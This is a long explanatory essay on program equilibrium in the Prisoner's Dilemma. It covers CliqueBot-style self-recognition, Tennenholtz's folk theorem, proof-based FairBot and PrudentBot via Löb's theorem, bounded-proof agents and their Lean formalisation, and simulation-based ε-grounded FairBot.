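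Howard's program, MIRROR, works like CliqueBot. In an imaginary tournament, five MIRRORs and five programs that always defect each play every other program once. Joint cooperation gives each player 2 points and joint defection gives each 1, so each MIRROR scores 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13, while each defector scores 9.

MIRROR receives only its opponent's code, so it needs another way to recognise its own text. It can't store a complete copy of itself, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. Howard instead writes a block of instructions and then repeats the block as quoted text. The program checks that the opponent's code consists of the quoted text, followed by the same text in quotation marks. Howard's version in the programming language BASIC has 37 lines: 18 of instructions, 18 that store those instructions as data, and one that marks the end.

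R. Preston McAfee had already found the same result in an unpublished 1984 paper, which Howard discovered just before going to press. Ariel Rubinstein discussed such programs again in a 1998 book. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave the idea its present name and a general theory, which starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge's *Program equilibrium* (2013) credits Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it.

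### Which payoffs can programs sustain?

Tennenholtz's main theorem applies to any finite game. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff to which the other players can hold that player, assuming the player responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat point is 1, because a player whose opponent always defects can choose only between payoffs of 0 and 1. A combination of strategies is "individually rational" if it gives every player at least their threat point. According to the theorem, every individually rational combination results from some program equilibrium. The strategies may be random, as long as each player randomises independently.

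In the proof, all players submit the same program, which stores an agreed strategy for each player and a set of punishments for each possible deviator. Each copy compares the other players' programs with its own text. If player i's program differs, the other copies play their parts in holding player i to the threat point. If all the programs match, each copy plays its player's agreed strategy.

For example, suppose that Row agrees always to cooperate, while Column agrees to cooperate with probability q. Row expects 3q and Column expects 3q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 2q:

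| q | Row's payoff | Column's payoff | Can programs sustain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.2 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.6 | No |

When q is 0.8, Column would lose by switching to DefectBot, which always defects. Row's program would detect the change and defect too, so Column's payoff would fall from 3.4 to 1. When q is 0.2, Row would do better to submit DefectBot, which guarantees at least 1. Any q from 1/3 upwards is sustainable, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the players should choose.

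Game theorists call this a "folk theorem", after a much older result about repeated games. Players in those games can sustain a similar range of payoffs by threatening to punish a deviation in later rounds. Programs can punish a deviation in a single round because they detect it before they move.

### Commitment devices

Players who randomise independently cannot achieve some good expected payoffs. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a game in which two players each fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. When each fights independently with probability p, each expects 2p² + 10p(1 − p), which is at most 3⅛, at p = 5/8. If a fair coin decided which of them fought, each would expect 5.

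Kalai and colleagues show that the players can achieve this without a coin or a mediator. Each player submits a commitment device, which plays the role of a program and includes a number between 0 and 1 that the player picked at random. The devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. Player 1 fights if the result is below 1/2, and player 2 fights otherwise. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add up to 1.3, which leaves 0.3, so player 1 fights. If either player picks uniformly at random, each player has a 1/2 chance of being the one who fights, whatever number the other submits. If a player's device specifies a different arrangement, the opponent's device fights, and the deviator gets at most 2.

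With devices of this kind, the players of any finite two-person game can reach every individually rational payoff, including those that require coordinated randomness. Tennenholtz's theorem does not reach all of these payoffs because it considers only players who choose their programs without randomising. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, points out that the same technique would work for programs if players could choose them at random.

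The devices can be as simple as a newspaper advertisement that commits a shop to a price. Conditional commitments can contradict each other, though. If two shops each promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each device respond to the other device rather than to the move it produces, so the text of the two advertisements must settle both prices. Commitment is also voluntary. A player may make an ordinary move instead, and the opponent's device can't react to which move it is.

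In another of their examples, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. For each spouse, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does. Two flexible lawyers will cooperate even if they have nothing else in common, whereas CliqueBot cooperates only with programs that match it character for character.

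### One extra space

If both players mean to submit CliqueBot but one types an extra space, each gets 1 instead of 3. Howard had noticed this problem. Many slightly different programs can recognise copies of themselves, and each cooperates only with its own type.

CliqueBot can't even cooperate with every program that has the same input-output mapping. Consider a program called Fan, which stores a copy of CliqueBot's text and cooperates only with an opponent whose code matches that copy. CliqueBot and Fan both cooperate with CliqueBot and defect against everyone else, so they make the same move against every opponent. Yet they earn different payoffs:

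| | Payoff against CliqueBot | Payoff against Fan |
|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 5 |
| Fan | 0 | 1 |

When the two meet, Fan cooperates but CliqueBot defects, because Fan's code differs from CliqueBot's. A game against CliqueBot is therefore an unfair problem in the earlier sense.

In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) compares CliqueBot with four other programs that can sustain cooperation, three based on proof and one on simulation. With suitable settings, the four cooperate with one another, but none achieves cooperation with CliqueBot. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for the same reason.

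This may not be a problem for players who can talk beforehand. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a buyer and a seller are unlikely to sign the same contract by chance, but can easily agree on one if they talk. Players who can't talk need a test that allows some differences between their programs. Howard suggested comparing only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that the programs could differ elsewhere. A program could also ignore spaces, or carry a list of acceptable opponents. But each of these methods allows only the differences that the programmer thought of. Even a program that ignored spaces and variable names would treat Adder and Divider as different, because their equivalence depends on a fact about arithmetic.

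A looser test can also be exploited, as with the tournament programs that looked for a friendly string in the opponent's code. Howard compares this to the "green-beard effect" in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a visible label and makes them help others with the same label. A mutant that had the label but didn't help could exploit them. CliqueBot avoids this problem because the label it checks is the entire program.

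### Why no program can predict every other program

A better test would look at what the opponent does, however its author wrote it. A short argument shows why no program can do this for every opponent. Suppose someone wrote a program called Predict that always halts and correctly reports the move any program will make against any other. Someone else could then write:

```
def spoiler(opponent_source):
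    if predict(my_source, opponent_source) == "cooperate":
        return "defect"
    return "cooperate"
```

Spoiler always halts, because Predict does. Spoiler defects if Predict reports that it will cooperate, and cooperates if Predict reports that it will defect. Predict is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist. The standard proof that no program can solve the halting problem has the same form.

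Tennenholtz ensures that every game has a result by allowing only programs without loops, which always finish. Fortnow allows any program but multiplies the submitting player's payoff by a number slightly below 1 for every step the program takes, and sets the payoff to zero if the program never halts. If that number is 1 − 10⁻¹², a billion steps reduce the payoff by about 0.1%. Under either rule, it is still impossible to write a program that predicts every other program.

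A program also can't always find the answer by running its opponent. Howard points out that two programs that try to simulate each other will run forever. A program that simulates only the first N steps can predict any opponent that finishes within them, but a program with a larger limit may be able to predict the first program. Howard concludes that there would be no "godlike program" above all the rest.

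A program can still predict many particular opponents. It might search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, as FairBot does, or run the opponent's code with a mechanism that stops the two programs from simulating each other forever. Proof search also needs a limit on proof length because, as Oesterheld notes, no program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof.

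## How can programs with different code prove that they will cooperate?

A program can recognise a cooperative opponent by proving what the opponent will do, without comparing the text of the two programs. FairBot does this, and Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, explains why two FairBots cooperate.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. FairBot uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can also describe programs and proofs, because both are texts and any text can be coded as a number.

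For a statement φ, the formula □φ stands for "PA has a proof of φ". This is a statement about numbers, so it can appear in PA's proofs. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ whenever it proves "if □φ, then φ".

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if □φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because anyone who trusts PA believes that whatever it proves is true, and so accepts "if □φ, then φ" for every φ. For example, if PA proved "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would also prove 0 = 1. So unless PA is inconsistent, it can't prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

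The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "if Ψ is provable, then φ". Logicians have a standard way to construct such sentences. Assume that PA proves "if □φ, then φ". The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose Ψ has a proof. PA then proves "if Ψ is provable, then φ". By checking the proof of Ψ, it also proves that Ψ is provable. It therefore proves φ.
2. PA can follow step 1, so it proves "if □Ψ, then □φ".
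3. Together with the assumption, this gives "if □Ψ, then φ". That is what Ψ says, so PA has now proved Ψ.
4. Since PA has proved Ψ, it also proves □Ψ, and φ follows from step 3.

Critch and colleagues conjecture that a more direct proof exists, one that refers to itself as a whole and begins with the statement that it is a proof of φ.

### Two FairBots

FairBot is short:

```
def fairbot(opponent_source):
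    if pa_proves("the opponent cooperates with fairbot"):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

Suppose for now that `pa_proves` checks every proof, however long, and returns False if none proves the statement. No real program can do this, but the assumption simplifies the logic.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot because it can easily prove that CooperateBot, which always cooperates, will do so. It defects against DefectBot because it cannot prove that DefectBot will cooperate, as long as PA proves only true statements. Its play against another FairBot looks circular, since each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Neither program has an instruction to go first, so both searches seem bound to fail. Critch and colleagues put a version of this question to about 100 computer science students and faculty. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, around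 95% predicted defection.

Both programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev proved this in an unpublished draft, and Barasz, Christiano and colleagues published the proof in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The proof works for two FairBots with different code. Let a be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and b be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

1. FairBot 1 cooperates if PA proves b, so □b → a.
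2. FairBot 2 cooperates if PA proves a, so □a → b.
3. A proof of "a and b" yields a proof of a and a proof of b, so □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b).
4. Steps 1 to 3 together give □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b).
5. PA can prove everything up to this point, so by Löb's theorem it proves a ∧ b.
6. PA therefore proves b, so FairBot 1 finds a proof and cooperates. PA also proves a, so FairBot 2 does the same.

The argument uses only the facts about the programs in steps 1 and 2, which describe what each does when it finds a proof. Neither program compares its code with the other's, so the two FairBots could be written in different programming languages. They could even use different proof systems, provided that the argument works in some system whose theorems both can prove.

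Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that the two FairBots' cooperation conflicts with causal reasoning. If they run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment, neither move affects the other, so each program would seem to do better by printing "defect" and collecting 5. But no program can get 5 against FairBot, because FairBot would find no proof that a defecting program cooperates, and would defect too. The proof that the two FairBots cooperate establishes the kind of logical link between outputs that Dai's theory had to assume.

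### What FairBot gives up

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, such a program never gets 0. FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA proves only true statements. Two FairBots are therefore in program equilibrium, because a player who switches to another program gets 1 if that program defects and at most 3 if it cooperates.

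FairBot earns 3 by cooperating with CooperateBot, but it could earn 5 by defecting, because CooperateBot would cooperate anyway. Barasz and colleagues argue that decency is no reason to cooperate with CooperateBot, and give the example of a person who has a cold and would rather stay at home than infect friends. The virus could mutate and put the person in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so it is like CooperateBot. Nobody would go out and spread the virus to reward it for staying mild. Someone who did care about the virus would have different payoffs, and the situation would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

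Their alternative, PrudentBot, adds a second test:

```
def prudentbot(opponent_source):
    if (pa_proves("the opponent cooperates with prudentbot")
        and pa1_proves("the opponent defects against defectbot")):
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot. The test uses PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because the proof has to assume that PA is consistent. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including "DefectBot cooperates", and FairBot would cooperate.

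The table gives the row program's payoff in each match:

| | FairBot | PrudentBot | CooperateBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four opponents, but it isn't the best program against every possible opponent. Against a program that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with CooperateBot, FairBot gets 3 and PrudentBot gets 1. Any program can do worse than another in this way, just as any decision theory can do worse than another if a judge punishes agents for using it.

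### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on whether certain statements are provable. These statements may concern the opponent's moves against the agent itself and against a fixed list of simpler modal agents, such as DefectBot. Writing X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y", the two programs become formulas:

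- FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot)
- PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(PA is consistent → not X(DefectBot))

In a modal agent's formula, every mention of the opponent's move lies inside a □. A theorem of provability logic then guarantees that the formulas for any two such agents have exactly one solution, so their moves depend only on their formulas.

The solution takes no proof search to find. One assigns each statement a truth value at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and counts □φ as true at a level if φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ is true there, as if PA were inconsistent. "PA is consistent" is therefore false at level 0 and true from level 1 upwards. The values eventually stop changing, and the final value is the program's actual move:

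| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

For example, FairBot's formula against DefectBot is □(DefectBot cooperates). This is true at level 0, where every □ statement is true, but false at level 1, because DefectBot defects at level 0. Two of the paper's authors wrote a program that checks the results this way.

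Modal agents treat two opponents alike whenever PA can prove that the opponents make the same moves against everyone. CliqueBot doesn't, so it isn't a modal agent. A modal agent can distinguish opponents only by what it can prove about them. If it tests only how the opponent treats the agent itself, it can't cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot, because both provably cooperate with it. PrudentBot therefore also needs to test how the opponent treats DefectBot.

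Two programs with the same input-output mapping can differ in how safe they are. JustBot cooperates with any opponent that provably cooperates with FairBot, so it makes the same moves as FairBot. But an opponent can exploit JustBot by comparing code and cooperating only if the text exactly matches FairBot's. This opponent and FairBot cooperate, and both get 3. The opponent defects against JustBot, but JustBot still cooperates because it has proved that the opponent would cooperate with FairBot, so JustBot gets 0. No modal agent can exploit JustBot like this, since a modal agent can't distinguish JustBot from FairBot.

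### Proofs of limited length

A real program can search only proofs of limited length, so Critch gave FairBot a limit of k characters per proof. This version defects if it finds no proof within that limit, and later work calls it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

With a limit on proof length, Löb's theorem might not help, because the proof that two DupocBots cooperate might exceed the limit. Critch therefore proved a bounded version of the theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a length limit that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of k. Suppose the proof system can prove, for every k, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. The system then proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

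For two DupocBots, p(k) is "DupocBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and f(k) is k. If either program finds a proof of p(k) within its limit, it cooperates and makes p(k) true, so the condition holds. One general argument proves p(k) for every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k only requires writing that number down, and doubling k adds just one binary digit. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, so it fits within the limit when k is large enough.

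Critch extended the result to programs with different code and different limits on proof length. Suppose each program cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other will cooperate. Then both cooperate if their limits are large enough and allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

Critch and colleagues compare DupocBot with its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. If CupodBot can only check proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

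CupodBot never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that its opponent will defect. It therefore seems more generous than DupocBot, but two CupodBots with a large limit defect against each other. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so the bounded theorem guarantees that such a proof exists, just as it guarantees a proof of cooperation for two DupocBots. In both pairings the programs find the proof and act on it, so their default actions don't determine the outcome.

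A program called CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will too". Critch and colleagues proved that, with large limits on proof length, CIMCIC cooperates with its copy and with DupocBot. Oesterheld proved, ignoring length limits, that CIMCIC and PrudentBot also cooperate with each other. Programs that choose randomly can cooperate too. Suppose two programs each cooperate with probability q after proving that the other cooperates with probability at least q. If q is 0.9 and their random draws are independent, both cooperate 81% of the time.

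### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that with large limits, DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they make opposite moves. If they do, DupocBot must be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector. But swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker, so one kind of statement might be easier to prove than the other.

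Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by designing a proof system that treats the two moves symmetrically. They added two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each move, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Swapping the symbols throughout a proof then gives another valid proof of the same length. The programs' names also have to swap, which required a special naming scheme.

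The argument, which they call transposition, then runs as follows:

1. Let DupocBot play x against CupodBot, and let CupodBot play y.
2. Swap the two moves everywhere in both programs. DupocBot becomes CupodBot, and CupodBot becomes DupocBot.
3. Each search succeeds after the swap exactly when it succeeded before. The program that is now CupodBot therefore plays the opposite of x, and the program that is now DupocBot plays the opposite of y.
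4. This is still a match between CupodBot and DupocBot, so CupodBot plays y. Hence y is the opposite of x, and exactly one program cooperates.
5. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every shared limit k. With the payoffs used here, DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects. Both statements are true, but neither has a proof within the limit, so both searches fail. If DupocBot had found its proof, it would have cooperated too and received only 3.

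Duclaux and colleagues also corrected an earlier claim about DIMCID, a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch and colleagues had stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. In fact, with a large limit it defects against every program:

1. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects.
2. "If DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is then also provable, because its first part is provably false.
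3. DIMCID finds that proof and defects.
4. A short proof that DIMCID defects would therefore make it defect, so by the bounded Löb theorem such a proof exists.

The agent that took $5 instead of $10 relied on the same kind of conditional.

### Proving that a search fails

PrudentBot's second test is harder when proofs have a length limit. To cooperate with DupocBot, PrudentBot has to prove that DupocBot defects against DefectBot, which means proving that DupocBot's search fails. The unlimited version can prove this in PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent. A program with a length limit has to fit an actual proof of the failure within that limit.

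Some failures have no proof that short. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. A successful search would have proved something false, so the search fails and the program defects. No proof of this defection can fit within k symbols, because the program would have found it.

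They built a PrudentBot that uses the same limit for both searches. It cooperates with its copy or with DupocBot if the necessary proof fits within that limit, and both players get 3. Otherwise, both defect and get 1. Nobody knows whether the proof fits, and the answer is tied to an open problem about how many symbols it takes to prove that no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to hold for limited programs with the right parameters, but this part is still unsettled. The same difficulty affects 9 of the 78 pairings among twelve other programs in the library that Duclaux and colleagues studied, and they determined the outcomes of the other 69.

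Duclaux and colleagues checked all this in Lean 4, a language in which a small trusted program verifies every step of a proof. The formalisation has about 159,000 lines and took roughly two months. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, and AI agents wrote most of the code. A reader who trusts Lean and its logic library only has to check that ten definitions express what was intended.

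About 96,000 of those lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs without making them too much longer, which the bounded Löb theorem requires. Critch and colleagues had assumed that verifying a proof of length n takes a proof of length proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit, in which the length of the verifying proof is bounded by a polynomial of degree 16 in n. This is enough because the argument verifies only proofs far shorter than k.

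### Soundness, proof systems and cost

FairBot is unexploitable only if its proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. Consistency isn't enough. For example, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a system that is consistent if PA is, by Gödel's theorem. A FairBot using this system could be exploited by an opponent that looks for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. FairBot would prove that this opponent cooperates, so it would cooperate and get a payoff of 0. For PA the risk seems small, since its axioms are plainly true of the whole numbers. The risk would be greater for a program that used extra assumptions about its opponent or the world, because one false assumption could be enough to make it cooperate with a defector.

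The results also depend on the proof system. Duclaux and colleagues proved the outcome of DupocBot against CupodBot for a system built to treat both moves alike. Step 3 of their argument could fail in a system where proofs about defection tend to be shorter. Whether two DupocBots cooperate depends less on the system, because their cooperation requires only a large enough limit and a system that can express computations and check its own proofs efficiently.

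The main practical objection is that the proof search takes too much computation. Critch and colleagues describe a search that tries every string of characters in alphabetical order. With 100 possible characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50, far too many to try. They reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If each program tried the known proof of cooperation first, both would stop in a fraction of a second.

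This works best when the designers know what kind of opponent to expect, because the details of the proof depend on both programs' code. To handle unfamiliar opponents, a proof search needs good methods for guessing which proofs to try. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots with such methods could run on an ordinary computer, and they ask how different the two programs could be before this stopped working. The Lean formalisation doesn't answer this, because it proves what the programs would do but doesn't run their searches.

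The theorems also don't establish how large the limit has to be. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists this as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific programs in a weak proof system and recording the smallest limit at which they cooperate. If the limit is too small, two DupocBots defect against each other, even though each would cooperate if it could prove that the other would.

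## Can programs cooperate by running each other?

Instead of searching for a proof about its opponent, a program can run the opponent's code and see what it does. The simplest version, which I'll call Copier here, gives the opponent its own code as input and copies the result:

```
def copier(opponent_source):
    return run(opponent_source, my_source)
```

Copier cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. But if both players submit Copier, the programs run each other forever, as Howard warned, and neither makes a move.

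### A random way out

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids the endless loop by giving the program a small probability, ε, of cooperating without looking at its opponent. The result is the ε-grounded FairBot:

```
def grounded_fairbot(opponent_source):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    return run(opponent_source, my_source)
```

Suppose that ε is 0.1 and that both players, A and B, submit this program. A's run might go as follows:

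1. A draws the random number 0.62. This is above 0.1, so A runs B.
2. The simulated B draws 0.35, so it runs A.
3. The simulated A draws 0.04, which is below 0.1, so it returns "cooperate".
4. The simulated B returns the same move, and so does the real A.

B's real run uses its own random numbers and may stop at a different depth, but it also ends in cooperation, because the innermost program always returns "cooperate" and the others pass this on.

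The probability of exactly k nested simulations is (1 − ε)^k × ε, so the average number is (1 − ε)/ε, or 9 when ε is 0.1. Including the original run, the average is 1/ε, or 10. The programs halt with probability 1, although there is no upper limit on the number of simulations in a run. Filan thought the repeated calls were wasteful when ε is very small. Oesterheld suggested that a compiler could recognise the pattern and work out the answer without making the calls.

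The program resembles tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here the "previous round" is a simulation. The two programs don't need the same ε, and only one needs a random exit, so a grounded FairBot also cooperates with Copier.

### How small must ε be?

If ε is too large, a player can profit by switching to a program that sometimes defects. Suppose the other program cooperates with probability p against grounded FairBot. Its real and simulated runs use separate random numbers, so grounded FairBot cooperates with probability

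c = ε + (1 − ε)p,

independently of the other program's real move. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the other player expects

3pc + 5(1 − p)c + (1 − p)(1 − c) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p².

Full cooperation (p = 1) gives 3, and constant defection (p = 0) gives 1 + 4ε. Constant defection therefore doesn't pay if ε is at most 1/2. To cover every other p, subtract the expected payoff from 3. The difference factors into

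(1 − p)(2 − 4ε − (1 − ε)p).

The second factor is smallest as p approaches 1, where it equals 1 − 3ε. No deviation pays if this is at least 0, so two grounded FairBots are in equilibrium when ε is above 0 and at most 1/3. The deviating player's expected payoffs for three values of ε are:

| | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.2 | 1.80 | 2.60 | 2.89 | 3 |
| ε = 0.4 | 2.60 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 3 |
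| ε = 0.6 | 3.40 | 3.30 | 3.14 | 3 |

When ε is 0.4, a program loses by always defecting but gains slightly by defecting occasionally. A rare defection gains 2, because the opponent is almost certainly cooperating. But raising the program's probability of defecting by p raises the opponent's by (1 − ε)p, and each defection by the opponent lowers the program's payoff by 3. Occasional defection therefore brings no gain only if 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, which again gives ε ≤ 1/3. Oesterheld gives a limit of 2/3 for a dilemma in which the temptation payoff is 4. Defecting then gains 1 whatever the opponent does, so occasional defection is no more tempting than constant defection.

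Unlike the proof-based FairBot, grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot it averages 1 − ε, while DefectBot averages 1 + 4ε. Like FairBot, it cooperates with CooperateBot. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld said that cooperating with CooperateBot could be sensible against a sophisticated designer. Such a designer might choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and each later program tests how its opponent behaves against the one before. A player who exploited CooperateBot would lose the cooperation of the second program. Against careless designers, a player has more reason to add a special test for CooperateBot.

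### Running more than one program

The same method can turn other repeated-game strategies into programs, as long as those strategies respond only to the opponent's last move. A program whose strategy depends on more than that must run more simulations. For example, in a three-player game, a program might run both opponents unless it takes the random exit. If all three programs do this, each run starts 2(1 − ε) others on average. With ε = 0.1, the simulations multiply faster than they stop, and the probability that they all finish is at most ε/(1 − ε), or 1/9.

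In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.7, 0.4, 0.05. The count is 2, so the program simulates two earlier rounds:

1. It runs every program, including itself, on the list starting at 0.05. Their count is 0, so they make their opening moves.
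2. It runs them again on the list starting at 0.4. Their count is 1, so they respond to the opening moves.
3. It chooses its real move in response to both rounds.

All the simulations stop at the same number in the list. A simulated program can't determine how many rounds come after its own, or therefore that it is in a simulation. If each program stores results instead of recalculating them, and the programs' strategies are quick to compute, the average running time is finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε.

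Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players whose programs share random numbers. These programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach together, including by coordinating their random choices, if each player gets more than their threat point. A player could try to escape detection by using private random numbers, so the programs treat this as a hidden move and punish it. The programs match a repeated game exactly only if they all use the same list and the same ε, though they still halt if their values of ε differ.

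In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the players instead watch a simulation of their own game before they move, and the simulated players may watch another simulation first. This setup is strategically equivalent to a repeated game, so the same kind of folk theorem holds.

### Without shared random numbers

If each program has only its own random numbers, two programs that simulate the same opponent may get different results. This makes it hard for them to punish a deviation together. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects alone gets 14 and leaves the others nothing. If two pirates each hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

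Suppose pirate 1 defects three-quarters of the time, and each of the others detects this and hires a lawyer with probability 3/4. The two detections are independent, so both hire a lawyer with probability 9/16. Pirate 1 then expects

9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75,

which is more than 10. Defecting in response wouldn't help the others either, because the rules let pirate 1 take the gold before they do. Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that use each other only by running them can sustain full cooperation here, as long as the programs don't punish a deviation by refusing to halt. With shared random numbers, the other two pirates can punish together, and full cooperation is an equilibrium.

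Simulation can also fall short with two players. Suppose a sender has $3 and can keep it or send it to a receiver. Sending doubles it to $6, and the receiver either returns $4 or keeps everything. If the receiver always returns the $4, the sender ends up with $4 and the receiver with $2. Suppose also that the sender's program runs the receiver's program once and sends the money only if the simulated receiver returns the $4. A receiver who keeps everything a quarter of the time gets the money with probability 3/4 and then averages $3, for an expected $2.25, which is more than the $2 from always returning the $4.

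Running the receiver's program twice, with separate random numbers, removes this temptation. The receiver now gets the money with probability 9/16, and its expected payoff is about $1.69. The sender can safely run two simulations because a receiver's program that always returns the $4 doesn't simulate anyone. When both programs simulate each other through the list of rounds, extra rounds don't provide the same protection, because a deviator can use one random number to choose its moves in all of them.

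Cooper and colleagues also prove a folk theorem that doesn't require shared randomness, for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 has this form. The version with 5, 3, 1 and 0 doesn't, but grounded FairBots can still sustain mutual cooperation in it. Nobody has determined exactly which payoffs simulation can sustain in general without shared randomness.

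### Paying to simulate

Running another program costs money, which changes the incentive to check it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games where only one player can simulate the other. In its example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to an AI system from a company called Bobble. If the system cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses everything and Bobble gains $150,000. If Alice can't simulate the system, she keeps her money.

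Now suppose that Alice can pay $7,000 to learn exactly what the system will do. She can't check every time in equilibrium, because Bobble would then always cooperate and checking would be a waste of money. Instead, Bobble defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly otherwise. Neither can gain by changing:

- **Alice** expects 0.93 × 25,000 − 7,000 = $16,250 from simulating, and 0.93 × 25,000 − 0.07 × 100,000 = $16,250 from trusting blindly.
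- **Bobble** gets $25,000 by cooperating, and 1/6 × 150,000 = $25,000 by defecting.

If simulation reduces Alice's payoff by less, Bobble defects less often. Alice simulates no more often than before, because Bobble's payoffs determine how often she must check. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation adds an equilibrium that is better for both players if it reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away still exists.

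Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a profitable business, after which the first would protect their savings with a password. If the second person could easily simulate the first person's choice of password, the second would steal the money. The first person expects this and refuses to start the business.

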